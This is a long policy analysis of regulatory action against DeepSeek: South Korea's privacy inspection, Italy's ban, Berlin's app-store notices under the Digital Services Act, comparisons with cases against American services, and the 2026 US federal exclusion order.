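DeepSeek put the app back in the Korean stores on 28 April, four days after the findings came out. Its new Korean terms named the four companies abroad that would receive users' data and stated that users could refuse the transfer. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* described this as only partial acceptance of the recommendations. When the app returned, a PIPC official could not yet confirm that the prompts already sent to Volcano had been deleted, which was probably the remedy that mattered most to the people who had typed them.

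### How the Korean case ended

The case seems to have ended on 27 November 2025, but the evidence is a bit thin. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* (2025), an entry in a database of regulatory decisions, lists the case as concluded on that date. The entry is based on the final of a government competition for good administrative practice, where the PIPC presented a finding on DeepSeek's voluntary suspension and corrections. The database shows no separate decision closing the case. The PIPC also had an interest in presenting its case to the competition as a success, so the presentation is not strong evidence that DeepSeek did everything the PIPC had asked.

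In September 2026 the PIPC recommended that five companies, including DeepSeek, improve how they handled privacy requests, according to NewsTomato's *개인정보 문의에 외국어 회신…개보위, 뤼튼·오픈AI 등 개선권고* (2026). It had checked firms that did badly in its 2025 review of privacy policies. DeepSeek had answered Korean users in Chinese, and Tesla's Korean company had answered them in English. Wrtn, a Korean AI company, had not answered at all, and OpenAI's and Nike's domestic agents had handled complaints poorly. DeepSeek's new fault was much like the others', and it received the same kind of recommendation.

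### Why the outcomes differed

Christakis and Raj offer three explanations: the PIPC had a record of tough enforcement, Korean law had stronger rules on local representatives, and DeepSeek cared more about the Korean market than about any single European one.

The PIPC has a strong enforcement record against companies with a lot to lose in South Korea. It fined Google and Meta record sums in 2022 and fined Meta another 21.6 billion won in 2024, according to IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*. In a case about the payment service Kakao Pay, it ordered the destruction of AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data. DeepSeek had less at stake, with only a month-old app in the country, and the PIPC would have found it about as hard to collect a fine in Hangzhou as the Garante would.

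The rules on representatives explain less, because South Korea strengthened them in April 2025, two months after DeepSeek had named its agent. The stricter version applies to foreign companies that already have a business unit in the country.

The market explanation has better support. Ko Hak-soo, who chaired the PIPC, told reporters in March 2025 that DeepSeek considered the Korean market important and had promised to try to comply, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek intends to comply with domestic laws* (2025). This is the regulator's account of what DeepSeek told it, and companies tend to flatter regulators. But it fits DeepSeek's conduct in Italy, where the company told the Garante it had no plans to enter the market and so had little reason to negotiate.

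The form of the Italian order probably made things worse, because it left DeepSeek little to negotiate. Obeying would have meant cutting off every user in Italy at once and conceding that the GDPR applied. South Korea's regulator, the PIPC, asked for much less at first, only a pause in new downloads, and then asked DeepSeek to complete a list of specific tasks.

On 21 May 2025 the Greek regulator ordered DeepSeek to appoint an EU representative. DeepSeek did so within a week, and the regulator closed that part of its investigation the next day. Greece applied the same law as Italy and is a smaller market, but its order required only one thing, which DeepSeek could do easily without stopping its service. This suggests that a narrow demand can work even where the regulator has little leverage. However, it is only one case, and by then DeepSeek had faced four months of pressure from other European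 regulators.

Cooperation also mattered, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the form of the demand. The Garante lifted its 2023 block on ChatGPT within weeks because OpenAI engaged with the regulator. DeepSeek might have received the same treatment if its first reply had been better. Christakis and Raj fairly point out that DeepSeek reportedly had fewer than 200 staff at the time and faced regulators in about a dozen countries at once, so some of its conduct in Europe may have been due to disorganisation rather than strategy.

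South Korea's milder approach also gave users more protection in at least one respect. From March 2025, Koreans could refuse to have their prompts used for training. In January 2026, Christakis and Raj still found no such option in DeepSeek's European service.

### Did access by the Chinese state decide either case?

The fact that the data went to China did not decide the Korean case. Nam said that ChatGPT and other AI services also sent data abroad, and that DeepSeek's fault was not telling users or obtaining their permission. The same objections would have applied if DeepSeek had secretly sent the prompts to a cloud company in Dublin. The remedy also suggests this, since DeepSeek still sends data to three companies in China under its corrected Korean terms. In its published recommendations, the PIPC asked for a legal basis, deletion and disclosure, but did not address what the Chinese authorities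 could demand from those companies.

The Chinese connection drew more attention to the case. The PIPC raised security concerns in its first week, and the flow of data to ByteDance made headlines. But several South Korean ministries dealt with the security question separately by blocking DeepSeek on their own computers, which may have made it easier for the PIPC to treat the app as a privacy problem with a list of fixes.

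The Italian case is less clear. The other breaches were enough to support the order when the Garante issued it, and the Garante never argued that Chinese officials might read the data. It treated storage in China as a security failing without explaining why. The most likely reason is that the Chinese state could access the data, but that is an inference.

The Garante has made no new decision since then, but DeepSeek has published European terms and named a representative, so the ban depends a little more each month on the sentence about storage in China. If the Garante reviewed the order and kept it on that ground alone, it would be applying the trigger test almost exactly, and DeepSeek could not fix the problem with better paperwork.

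## Why did Germany turn to the app stores?

Germany's privacy regulators faced the same problem with DeepSeek as Italy's Garante did. The company had no European office and probably few assets in the EU, so it could ignore an order without losing much. In June 2025 the Berlin regulator tried to get around this by writing to Apple and Google, which distribute the DeepSeek app and have a lot to lose in Europe.

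Each of Germany's sixteen states has its own data protection commissioner. On 14 February 2025, eight of them opened a joint review of DeepSeek, according to heise's *Data protection authorities initiate proceedings against DeepSeek*. They began by checking whether the company had named an EU representative. Several regulators demanded that it name one within four weeks, according to minutes from the DSK (2025), the conference through which German regulators coordinate. DeepSeek named one only after the Greek regulator's order in May.

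A representative gives regulators an address to write to but does little to help them collect fines. Under the EDPB's guidelines, a regulator may send a company's fine to its representative, who does not have to pay it. Meike Kamp, the Berlin commissioner, could have fined DeepSeek but decided against it because she could not have enforced the fine in China, according to The Edge Singapore (2025). She could also have issued a formal ban like the Italian one, but it would have bound only DeepSeek. Berlin's own account of the case mentions no such order.

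### Berlin's case against DeepSeek

On 6 May 2025, six days after the Irish decision on TikTok, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection asked DeepSeek to remove its apps from the German app stores, stop sending personal data to China, or meet the GDPR's conditions for those transfers. DeepSeek did none of these. Bloomberg Law's *Apple, Google Told DeepSeek App Is Illegal in Germany* (2025) reported that the company had ignored the request, whereas the commissioner's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*, reports that it refused.

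Berlin's data protection authority could show more easily than the Garante that the GDPR applied. Both German app stores carried DeepSeek with a German description, and the app worked in German, which is clear evidence that DeepSeek was offering it to people in Germany.

In its statement of 27 June, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) found that DeepSeek had breached Article 46(1), the rule on safeguards for data sent abroad. Kamp said DeepSeek had not given her office "convincing evidence" of equivalent protection. She doubted there was such protection because Chinese authorities have extensive rights to data held by Chinese companies, and DeepSeek's users have no enforceable rights or effective remedies in China.

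This argument, including its burden of proof, is close to the one against TikTok. But TikTok had paid lawyers to study Chinese law and gave the Irish regulator their findings to examine for flaws. DeepSeek seems to have offered little or nothing, so the Berlin regulator could reach its finding without a long inquiry.

The finding also meets the trigger test more clearly than anything in the Italian or South Korean cases. Berlin's case would have failed if the data had been in Dublin, out of the Chinese authorities' reach. It did not rely on an untranslated privacy policy or a missing representative. Other German regulators had noticed the same risk. LfD Niedersachsen, the Lower Saxony regulator, pointed to DeepSeek's own warning that Chinese law could oblige it to give data to the intelligence service and security authorities.

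### What a notice requires of an app store

On the day of its statement, Berlin's regulator sent notices to Apple Distribution International and Google Ireland, the companies that run the two stores in Europe. It had coordinated with the regulators of Baden-Württemberg, Rhineland-Palatinate and Bremen, and had informed the Federal Network Agency, which enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA) in Germany.

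The Digital Services Act (DSA) is a 2022 EU law on the duties of companies that carry or host other people's content. It defines illegal content very broadly, as information that breaks EU or national law either in itself or through its connection with an activity such as providing a service. Along with hate speech and counterfeit goods, the definition can plausibly include an app whose code is harmless but whose operator handles data unlawfully on a server in Hangzhou.

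Article 16 requires hosting companies to let anyone report content they consider illegal. The report must explain why the content is illegal and where to find it. The company must examine the report carefully and without bias, but it does not have to agree with it. It must then tell the sender its decision and how to contest it. A privacy regulator's report has the same legal status as an ordinary user's, though a company will probably read it more attentively.

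The pressure comes from Article 6, which protects hosting companies from liability for illegal content only if they do not know about it or remove it quickly once they do. But under Article 16, a notice counts as knowledge only if a diligent company could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". Berlin's notice probably failed this test, because to agree with it, Apple's lawyers would have needed a view on Chinese surveillance law and on the disputed meaning of "transfer".

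An order under Article 9 works differently:

| | Article 16 notice | Article 9 order |
|---|---|---|
| Who can send it | Anyone | A national court or authority |
| What it needs | An explanation of why the content is illegal | A power in EU or national law to give the order |
| What the company must do | Examine the notice, decide and reply | Report whether and when it carried out the order |
| Where to contest it | The company's complaint system, an outside dispute body or a court | A court |

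Article 9 sets out what a removal order must contain and requires the company to report back, but the power to issue the order and the duty to obey it must come from another law. The GDPR's corrective powers apply to controllers and processors, and Apple is neither for the prompts that people type into DeepSeek. A Berlin order against Apple would therefore have needed some other legal basis, which may be why Kamp sent a notice instead.

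### Apple and Google refused

Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back* reports that by August 2025 Google had said of DeepSeek, "We don't intend to remove the app," and Apple had not replied. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection later recorded that both companies had refused to remove it. Christakis and Raj found DeepSeek still in both German stores in late January 2026.

The annual report does not give the companies' reasons for not removing the app, but the difficulty of the legal question is likely one of them. Google also has a rival chatbot, Gemini, so removing a competitor on contested legal grounds could have led to complaints that it was suppressing competition. Removal would have achieved only part of what Berlin wanted, because people could still have used the website or copies of the app they had already installed.

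Berlin planned to complain to both companies under Article 20 of the DSA, which requires platforms to reconsider their decisions when someone objects. If that failed, it could go to an outside dispute body under Article 21, but that body could not impose a binding result. No outcome of either step appears to be public. If Berlin thought the stores were handling notices badly, it would also have to turn to the Irish authorities or the European Commission, which have the main powers to supervise the stores under the DSA because both operators are Irish companies.

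Iceland, which applies the GDPR as a member of the European Economic Area, publicised Berlin's notices but does not appear to have sent any of its own. On 9 July, the government portal Ísland.is published *Google and Apple informed that the Smart Application DeepSeek does not meet legal requirements* (2025), which repeated Berlin's legal reasoning and mentioned a possible block only in Germany. The report attributed the notices to the German government, although they came from an independent state regulator.

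### Did DeepSeek transfer any data?

Théodore Christakis, a law professor and co-author of *DeepSeek One Year Later*, has made the most detailed criticism of Berlin's approach. He thinks Berlin used the wrong part of the GDPR. On the EDPB's reading, people who type questions into DeepSeek are not making a transfer, so DeepSeek cannot have breached Article 46. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* summarises his argument.

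This would be a strong objection if Berlin had complained only that prompts go to China. Kamp's statement reads that way in places. She described the unlawful act as "the transfer of user data by DeepSeek to China". But the same press release says that DeepSeek passes the data to Chinese data processors, a separate step that meets all three of the EDPB's conditions for a transfer.

The EDPB's guidelines cover almost exactly this situation. In a second version of the dress-shop example, the Singapore shop hires a processor outside the EEA to handle its orders, and the shop makes a transfer when it passes Maria's details to that processor.

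Christakis and Raj quote Berlin's reference to processors but still treat the case as one of direct collection. In the annual report, which came out after Christakis's article, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection more clearly ties the breach to handing data over to processors (*Auftragsverarbeiter*). On that version of the facts, Berlin's legal theory holds up.

The facts are less certain, because Berlin has not publicly named any of these processors. They could be separate cloud companies or other firms in DeepSeek's own group, and either would count as processors if they handle the data on DeepSeek's behalf. The best supporting evidence comes from South Korea, where DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to Volcano, but DeepSeek reportedly stopped nearly four weeks before Berlin wrote to it. DeepSeek may well have used other processors for German users' data, but the Korean findings don't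 show whether it did.

Even if Berlin is right, its argument leaves a large gap. DeepSeek could stop using outside processors and do all the work on its own servers in Hangzhou. On the EDPB's reading, there would then be no transfer, although Chinese officials could demand the prompts from DeepSeek as easily as before. Christakis and Raj prefer a finding under Article 32, the security rule that the Garante used. That would avoid this problem, but it would not apply the essential equivalence test, the part of the GDPR that deals most directly with foreign surveillance.

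### Was a notice the wrong tool?

Christakis also objects to the use of Article 16, because a notice leaves a private company to decide a complicated privacy dispute under some pressure from a public authority that has not made a binding decision. If regulators in several countries sent such notices, an app could be illegal in one member state and acceptable in the next without any court having considered it. Christakis would prefer an Article 9 order, which is binding and which a court can review.

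Both companies said no, so the worry about pressure looks somewhat overstated. The outcome does support the worry about who decides, because Apple and Google ended up ruling on a question of EU law that Berlin had not put to a judge. Berlin could at least have issued a formal order against DeepSeek before writing to the stores. Even if DeepSeek had ignored it, the stores would have had a binding decision to consider, or a court judgment if DeepSeek had appealed.

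The argument about differences between countries is weaker, because it applies to Article 9 orders too. The DSA limits an order's territorial scope to what is strictly necessary, so a German order would probably remove the app in Germany and leave it in the French store.

Berlin has said little in reply. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection calls the notice a "pragmatic approach" that combines the EU's digital laws to deal with serious privacy breaches, and intends to keep examining transfers to China. heise's *Berlin data protection authority wants DeepSeek to be blocked in app stores* pointed out that regulators normally punish GDPR breaches with fines and that a block would be new. That is fair, but Kamp, the commissioner, had already judged fines useless here.

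In December 2025, the EU's Court of Justice made it less clear how the GDPR and the DSA fit together. It held in *Russmedia*, a case about a false advertisement on a Romanian website, that an online marketplace could not use the hosting exemption to escape its own GDPR duties for personal data in its users' advertisements. According to Tech Policy Press' *In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe's Rules for Online Speech*, people who base a removal request on the GDPR can now argue more credibly that the DSA's notice process does not apply. The ruling probably matters less for DeepSeek, because the advertisement contained someone's personal data, while DeepSeek's app store listing does not contain users' prompts.

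Christakis accepts that European regulators have a real enforcement gap. The example in the Cross-Border Data Forum summary is Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company that several European regulators have fined with little effect. Christakis proposes two tracks to deal with such companies:

1. If a company has a presence in the EU or cooperates with regulators, they should use the GDPR's own powers.
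2. If a company has no EU base and refuses to cooperate, an authority may use an Article 9 order against the platforms that distribute its service, but only as a last resort and with a right of appeal.

This division is sensible, and it would have required Berlin to do more before approaching Apple and Google. But it still needs a law that lets a privacy regulator give orders to an app store, and the DSA is not such a law. The division also depends on how regulators define cooperation. DeepSeek rejected Berlin's request, but by 27 June it had complied with the Greek order and rewritten its privacy policy for Europe, so a judge might reasonably have put it on the first track.

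## Are Chinese services treated differently from American and European ones?

Berlin's case against DeepSeek depended on what the Chinese state can demand from companies, but it does not show that regulators treat Chinese services more harshly than others. Italy and South Korea are the best places to test this, because their regulators have acted against technology companies from several countries.

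| Service and home country | Authority | Main complaint | Remedy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika (US) | Garante, Italy | No legal basis, no age checks | Suspension in 2023, €5 million fine in 2025 | Company went to court |
| ChatGPT (US) | Garante | No legal basis for training, poor information, no age checks | Provisional ban in 2023, €15 million fine in 2024 | Service back within a month; court annulled the fine |
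| DeepSeek (China) | Garante | Missing information, no EU representative, storage in China | "Definitive" ban in 2025 | Still in force |
| Facebook (US) | Garante | Opening phone photos without consent | €805 million fine in 2026, feature off by default | Deadline still running |
| Grok (US) | DPC, Ireland | Training on Europeans' public posts | Urgent court action in 2024 | X agreed to stop |
| Clearview AI (US) | Several in Europe | Mass facial recognition | Fines, one of them €20 million | Little effect |
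| AliExpress (China) | PIPC, South Korea | Sending shoppers' details abroad without telling them | 1.97 billion won fine in 2024, new privacy policy | No known suspension |
| Kakao Pay (South Korea) | PIPC | Sending 40 million users' data to Alipay without consent | 8.3 billion won in fines in 2025 | Alipay had to erase its scoring model |
| DeepSeek (China) | PIPC | Sending data abroad without telling users | Pause in downloads, recommendations in 2025 | App back after ten weeks |
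| DeepSeek (China), Le Chat (France), Nova AI (Turkey) | Consumer authority, Italy | Weak warnings about false answers | Binding promises | No fine, no finding of a breach |

### Italy had already blocked American chatbots

In February 2023 the Garante ordered the American firm Luka to suspend its chatbot Replika in Italy because of risks to children, according to Insurance Journal (2025). It later fined Luka €5 million. According to the EDPB's summary of the decision, Replika had no age checks even though the company claimed to exclude minors.

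A few weeks later, on 30 March 2023, the Garante's president issued an urgent order against OpenAI under Article 58(2)(f), the power the regulator later used against DeepSeek. A bug in ChatGPT had caused a data breach ten days earlier. OpenAI seems to have had even less warning than the two days DeepSeek had. The Rome court that heard OpenAI's challenge to its later fine mentions no request for information before 4 April, five days after the order (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

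OpenAI closed ChatGPT to users in Italy and offered to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI made the changes it listed, and the service returned on 28 April. By then OpenAI had made its privacy policy easier to find and given Europeans a form to keep their data out of training, as IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reports.

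The Garante had done much the same to two American companies, so it is hard to argue that it chose a ban because DeepSeek was Chinese.

The terms for DeepSeek were harsher, though. The Garante gave it a "definitive" ban without conditions, whereas OpenAI got a provisional ban and, within two weeks, a list of things to fix. OpenAI's cooperation probably explains the list, but not why the ban was provisional, because the Garante chose that before OpenAI had replied. By the time DeepSeek was banned, it had already told the regulator that the GDPR did not apply to it.

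Clothoff, an app that makes fake nude images of real people without their consent, is a more awkward comparison. It is run by a company in the British Virgin Islands. The Garante opened an investigation in August 2025 and announced an emergency block on 3 October, according to datenschutz notizen's *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders an immediate stop to deepfake app*. That block was provisional too, and it is odd that such an app got the milder form of order.

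The Garante's largest fine also fell on an American company. Xinhua's *Italy fines Meta 805 mln euros over access to Android users' data* (2026) reports that the regulator fined Meta €805 million in November 2026 because Facebook's Android app opened photos and videos on users' phones without their consent. Meta could keep running the app but had 60 days to switch the feature off by default and ask for consent properly. A chatbot cannot switch off its handling of prompts in the same way.

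Character.AI, an American service that lets people chat with invented characters, received a much smaller penalty. In July 2026 the Garante fined its operator €158,000, partly for naming an EU representative late, according to the Italian newswire Radiocor (2026). DeepSeek was banned partly for having no EU representative, but its ban had several other grounds.

### The consumer authority's cases

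Italy's competition and consumer authority, the AGCM, investigated three chatbot companies at about the same time: DeepSeek, the French firm Mistral, and a Turkish firm whose app Nova AI gives access to several models, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek. The AGCM objected that none warned users clearly enough that chatbots can give false answers. All three promised to improve, and the AGCM closed the cases without a fine or a finding of infringement, according to The Next Web's *Italy's antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI*. Breaking the promises could cost each company about $11.6 million.

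DeepSeek promised the most, and the AGCM (2025) accepted its commitments on 16 December 2025. The company agreed to display permanent warnings in Italian, add extra warnings to medical, legal and financial answers, translate its terms of use fully into Italian, and work to reduce how often its models make things up. It also agreed to show the Italian terms to anyone with an Italian IP address. In January 2025 it had told the Garante that it had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to. The AGCM therefore approved plans for an Italian version of a service that the Garante had banned.

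DeepSeek's nationality made no visible difference here. All three companies had the same fault and cooperated, and the AGCM had no reason under consumer law to ask where users' prompts were sent.

### How OpenAI escaped its fine

The Garante's case against OpenAI continued after ChatGPT returned to Italy. In November 2024 the regulator fined OpenAI €15 million, mainly for training its models before identifying a legal basis, informing users poorly and failing to check ages. It also found that OpenAI had not reported the March 2023 breach to it, and ordered the company to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

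On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma annulled the Garante's entire decision against OpenAI without examining whether the company had broken the law. The Irish regulator, the DPC, had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's European establishment in February 2024, nine months before the fine. The court held that the one-stop shop made the DPC the lead regulator from then on, and that the Garante should have sent its file to Ireland.

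The Garante had argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended by that date. The judge replied that a regulator's competence would then depend on the kind of breach, which is part of what the case has to decide. Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* lists no appeal in its timeline.

Christakis and Monga (2026) argue in *Establish, Then Escape?* that the ruling leaves a gap, because the DPC may have no power over what OpenAI did before it had an Irish office. In their example, if DeepSeek opened a European office a month before a regulator fined it, the fine would be invalid under the court's reasoning, and perhaps no regulator could impose another.

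A European office therefore greatly helps a company under investigation. OpenAI has one, while DeepSeek told the AGCM that it had no premises outside China. Chinese companies can open one too, as TikTok did, but the office must then justify every data transfer to China.

### Regulators that only asked questions

The pressure on DeepSeek has been milder than the bans alone suggest. Christakis and Monga count about a dozen European authorities investigating it in parallel, but only the Garante appears to have banned it. Berlin's attempt to get it removed from the app stores failed. Regulators in Ireland, France, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and Lithuania appear to have gone no further than asking questions or advising users.

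Regulators responded similarly to ChatGPT in 2023. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) lists investigations in Spain, Poland, France and several German states. None has produced a published final decision on ChatGPT's launch. Many regulators asked questions about both chatbots, but only Italy banned them, so the Garante's willingness to impose bans probably explains more than the company's nationality.

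Regulators responded to DeepSeek faster than to ChatGPT. The Garante wrote to DeepSeek eight days after the release of R1, whereas ChatGPT had been public for four months when the Garante acted. But according to the AGCM's decision, Italians had been able to open DeepSeek's chat page since 2 November 2023. Regulators seem to have ignored the service for almost fifteen months, even though it was Chinese throughout. They became interested when it became popular, although press coverage in those weeks also focused heavily on China.

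European regulators have also acted forcefully in cases involving American services. In August 2024 the DPC went to the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended that September. No regulator is known to have taken DeepSeek to court in this way. The Garante's report on its work in 2025 (Garante, 2026) also mentions a formal warning to people who use platforms such as Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff to make deepfakes.

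Clearview AI, the facial recognition company, is probably the closest American match for DeepSeek at the time of its first response to Italy, because it too has been beyond the practical reach of European regulators. They have fined Clearview, in one case €20 million, but not DeepSeek. But Clearview's business is far more intrusive than a chatbot, so one would expect a heavier penalty even from regulators with no view on either country.

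### South Korea punished the same fault in several companies

South Korean law generally requires companies to inform people and get their consent before sending their data abroad. In one of two earlier cases that IAPP describes, the Chinese shopping site AliExpress passed Korean customers' details to sellers in other countries without telling the customers. The PIPC, South Korea's privacy regulator, fined it 1.97 billion won in July 2024 and made it rewrite its privacy policy and account-closing procedure.

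Kakao Pay, a Korean payment service, sent the data of 40 million users to Alipay in China. Alipay used the data, without notice or consent, to build a model that scored customers for Apple's payment service. In January 2025 the PIPC imposed 8.3 billion won in fines and ordered Alipay to erase the model. The Korean company's fine, over data that went to China, was much larger than AliExpress's.

The published sanctions against DeepSeek did not include a fine, whereas Meta was fined in 2024 for inferring users' religious and political views for advertising. Fines are an imperfect measure of severity because they depend partly on a company's turnover, and DeepSeek's app had been in the country for only a month. But the order does not suggest that Chinese companies are treated more harshly.

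Nam Seok of the PIPC said that services such as ChatGPT "also transfer data abroad", but that DeepSeek "failed to inform users or obtain permission", according to Korea JoongAng Daily.

DeepSeek fared worse in one respect. The PIPC asked for its app to be removed from app stores during the inspection, and there is no sign that it asked the same of AliExpress or Kakao Pay. The PIPC's reason was that DeepSeek would need time to comply. That could apply to most new foreign apps with an untranslated privacy policy, but it would be more persuasive if there were an American example.

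### The legal gap between the United States and China

In Europe, part of the difference is in the rules themselves. The Commission's adequacy decision of July 2023, which underlies the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, lets European businesses send personal data to participating American companies without first assessing American surveillance law. TikTok had to make that kind of assessment for China, and got it wrong. While the decision stands, a national regulator cannot forbid a transfer it covers because American intelligence agencies might read the data. China has no such decision, so regulators can always consider that risk when data is sent there.

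The DPC's cases against Meta and TikTok show the difference this makes. In May 2023 the DPC fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Facebook users' data to the United States in breach of Article 46(1), which TikTok later breached too, and ordered Meta to suspend the transfers. The fine was more than twice TikTok's, so the DPC was not lenient towards the American company. But the Commission adopted the new framework before the suspension took effect, so Meta's transfers could continue, while TikTok had to ask a court for a delay.

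The framework may not last. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the adequacy decision. EU Law Analysis (2025) explains that because Latombe sued directly instead of through a national court, he had to show both that the decision affected him personally and that it was wrong. The court dismissed the case on 3 September 2025. According to the National Law Review, it seems to have judged American law as it stood in July 2023, without considering later changes in Washington.

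Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October 2025, and the other parties include Ireland and the United States (EUR-Lex, *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe*, 2025). The court does not appear to have ruled yet. After the two *Schrems* judgments, an American company would be unwise to treat the framework as permanent.

### How much selectivity do the cases show?

There is only weak evidence that Chinese services are treated differently under the ordinary privacy rules, such as informing users, having a legal basis and obtaining consent. Regulators have enforced these rules against American, Korean and Chinese companies, and DeepSeek often fared no worse than the others. The treatment of data transfers clearly does differ, because of the Commission's decision on the United States rather than the regulators' actions. People who think American surveillance law really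 is better controlled will consider that decision accurate, while those who expect Latombe's challenge to succeed will see it as a political favour to an ally.

DeepSeek's worse compliance explains much of what happened to it in its first weeks. It explains less well why the Italian ban has stayed in place since DeepSeek improved its compliance, although DeepSeek may never have asked the Garante to lift it.

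Separating the two explanations properly would require comparing companies that behave alike but differ in nationality. A regulator could send the same questions to chatbot companies from several countries, including lesser-known Chinese ones, and publish how it treated each answer. The PIPC has come closest to this with its September 2026 recommendations, which treated DeepSeek and OpenAI alike. In Europe, the best test may come from Latombe's appeal. If the court struck down the framework, regulators would have to ask the same questions about ChatGPT that Berlin asked about DeepSeek, and decide whether to write to Apple and Google about that app too.

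## How do declared security bans on foreign AI work?

While privacy regulators were writing to DeepSeek, governments were also openly restricting it on national security grounds, mostly by keeping it off their own computers. The most formal of these measures is a US order, Exclusion and Removal Order #2026-01, in which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) told federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove the ones they had. The order is dated 24 July 2026, but DHS did not publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, until 20 October.

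### Who recommends and who decides

DHS acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, a law about suppliers that the government considers too risky to buy from. The Federal Acquisition Security Council, made up of officials from several departments, assesses these suppliers with help from the intelligence agencies, but it can only recommend an order. According to the National Law Review, the homeland security secretary decides on its recommendations for civilian agencies, the defence secretary for the Pentagon, and the director of national intelligence for the intelligence agencies.

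According to Mondaq's *DNI issues first FASCSA exclusion and removal order against Acronis AG*, the council notifies the supplier, which then has 30 days to respond. The council does not publish its recommendations, so the public can read the order that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued against DeepSeek, but not the recommendation behind it or the accompanying evidence.

The act does not target any one country. The director of national intelligence issued the first public order under it in September 2025. The legal blog Inside Government Contracts reported that the order covered every product of Acronis, a Swiss company that makes backup software.

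### What agencies have to remove

According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), the order requires agencies to immediately exclude DeepSeek and its affiliates from purchases, including from lists of approved products and online government marketplaces. Agencies must also remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, along with other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations".

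That last phrase is the hardest part to apply. It clearly covers a helpdesk chatbot that sends its questions to DeepSeek's API. Woollacott (2026), in *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, reads it as covering any technology built with the aid of DeepSeek's models, which might include a payroll program whose developers used DeepSeek to write some of the code. It is also unclear how far the phrase applies to downloaded weights that an agency runs itself. An agency would struggle to find all of this software, as Udinmwen (2026) also points out in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*.

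Contractors will probably do much of the work. Those whose federal contracts include the standard clause on these orders must watch for new orders and make a reasonable inquiry into whether they use the banned products.

An agency that wants to keep a banned product can request an exception in writing within 60 days of the order. It needs a "compelling justification", such as the effect of removal on a critical part of its work, and can propose other ways to reduce the risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of DHS, approves or rejects each request. DHS encourages agencies to monitor their network traffic and log unusual activity until the products are gone, but does not require it.

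EconoTimes' *DHS Files DeepSeek Order Notice 87 Days After Its Listed Release Date* (2026) points out the gap between signing and filing. If the 60 days ran from 24 July, they ended on 22 September, four weeks before the public could read the order. Agencies may well have received copies in July, but their software suppliers had no published text to check their products against.

### What the order leaves alone

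Private companies and individuals in the United States can still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). The ban covers work use by federal civilian employees, so a Treasury official can still use it at home.

The order also leaves out other Chinese models, because it names only DeepSeek and its affiliates. Senator Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, complained in a letter to the commerce secretary that defence contractors were writing software with Cursor, a coding tool whose agent was based on Kimi, a model from a different Chinese company (Cotton, 2026). He wanted the government to extend its restrictions to more Chinese models and to ban all its contractors from using them. The letter is dated 29 July, five days after the DeepSeek order, but does not mention it, perhaps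 because Cotton had not heard of the order or could not discuss it.

DHS also left out systems for the most sensitive intelligence material and the civilian agencies' national security systems, which handle work such as intelligence and classified communications. Congress had covered some of those systems in the annual defence act in December 2025. According to ETO, a Georgetown University group that keeps a database of AI laws, the act bans the DeepSeek app and any successor from the intelligence community's national security systems. The director of national intelligence has to write the rules for removing the app, including from systems that contractors run. The act allows exceptions for national security work and research, as long as someone manages the risk. According to Cotton's letter, the Pentagon had already barred its own staff and contractors from using DeepSeek.

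American officials therefore needed several separate measures to keep one chatbot off government machines.

### The risks DHS cites

DHS begins its summary of the risks with much the same worry as the Berlin regulator, that Chinese law gives the state wide access to private companies' systems. The first harm it describes concerns personal data. People who open a DeepSeek account provide identifying information, and the service may also track their devices. Sensitive information in their prompts may reach China, where it could yield "actionable intelligence on US persons and/or government programs", according to the notice Woollacott quotes.

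Kamp, the Berlin commissioner, and Mullin objected to the same danger for different reasons. Kamp was concerned that users have no enforceable rights in China. Mullin objected to what the Chinese authorities might learn about Americans and their government, and would presumably have done so even if users could enforce their rights in Chinese courts.

DHS also wrote that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". It gave no example of malware in a DeepSeek model, and the evidence it cited for vulnerabilities was research on the company's iPhone app. That is weak evidence about the models, which are separate software. Still, the claim extends the argument to risks that privacy law barely covers.

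The sources in the order's footnotes include DeepSeek's privacy policy, a House committee report and an analysis of the app by NowSecure, a mobile security company. Any privacy regulator could have used them. Introl's *DeepSeek Bans Spread Across Governments as Security Concerns Mount* reports that Feroot, a security company, found code linked to China Mobile, a state-controlled telecoms company, in the website's login system. Researchers at the University of Calgary and UC Berkeley confirmed the finding. The code shows a technical connection but doesn't prove that officials collected anything through it.

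### Blocks on government devices

Most governments that acted against DeepSeek took a simpler approach than DHS, using their authority as employers to decide what software their staff use.

| Government | Date | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 31 January 2025 | Digital ministry told public bodies not to use DeepSeek |
| Texas | 31 January 2025 | Governor barred it, with several other Chinese apps, from state devices |
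| Australia | 4 February 2025 | Home Affairs department ordered its removal from government systems and devices |
| South Korea | February 2025 | Foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked it on work computers |
| New York | 10 February 2025 | Governor barred it from state devices and networks |
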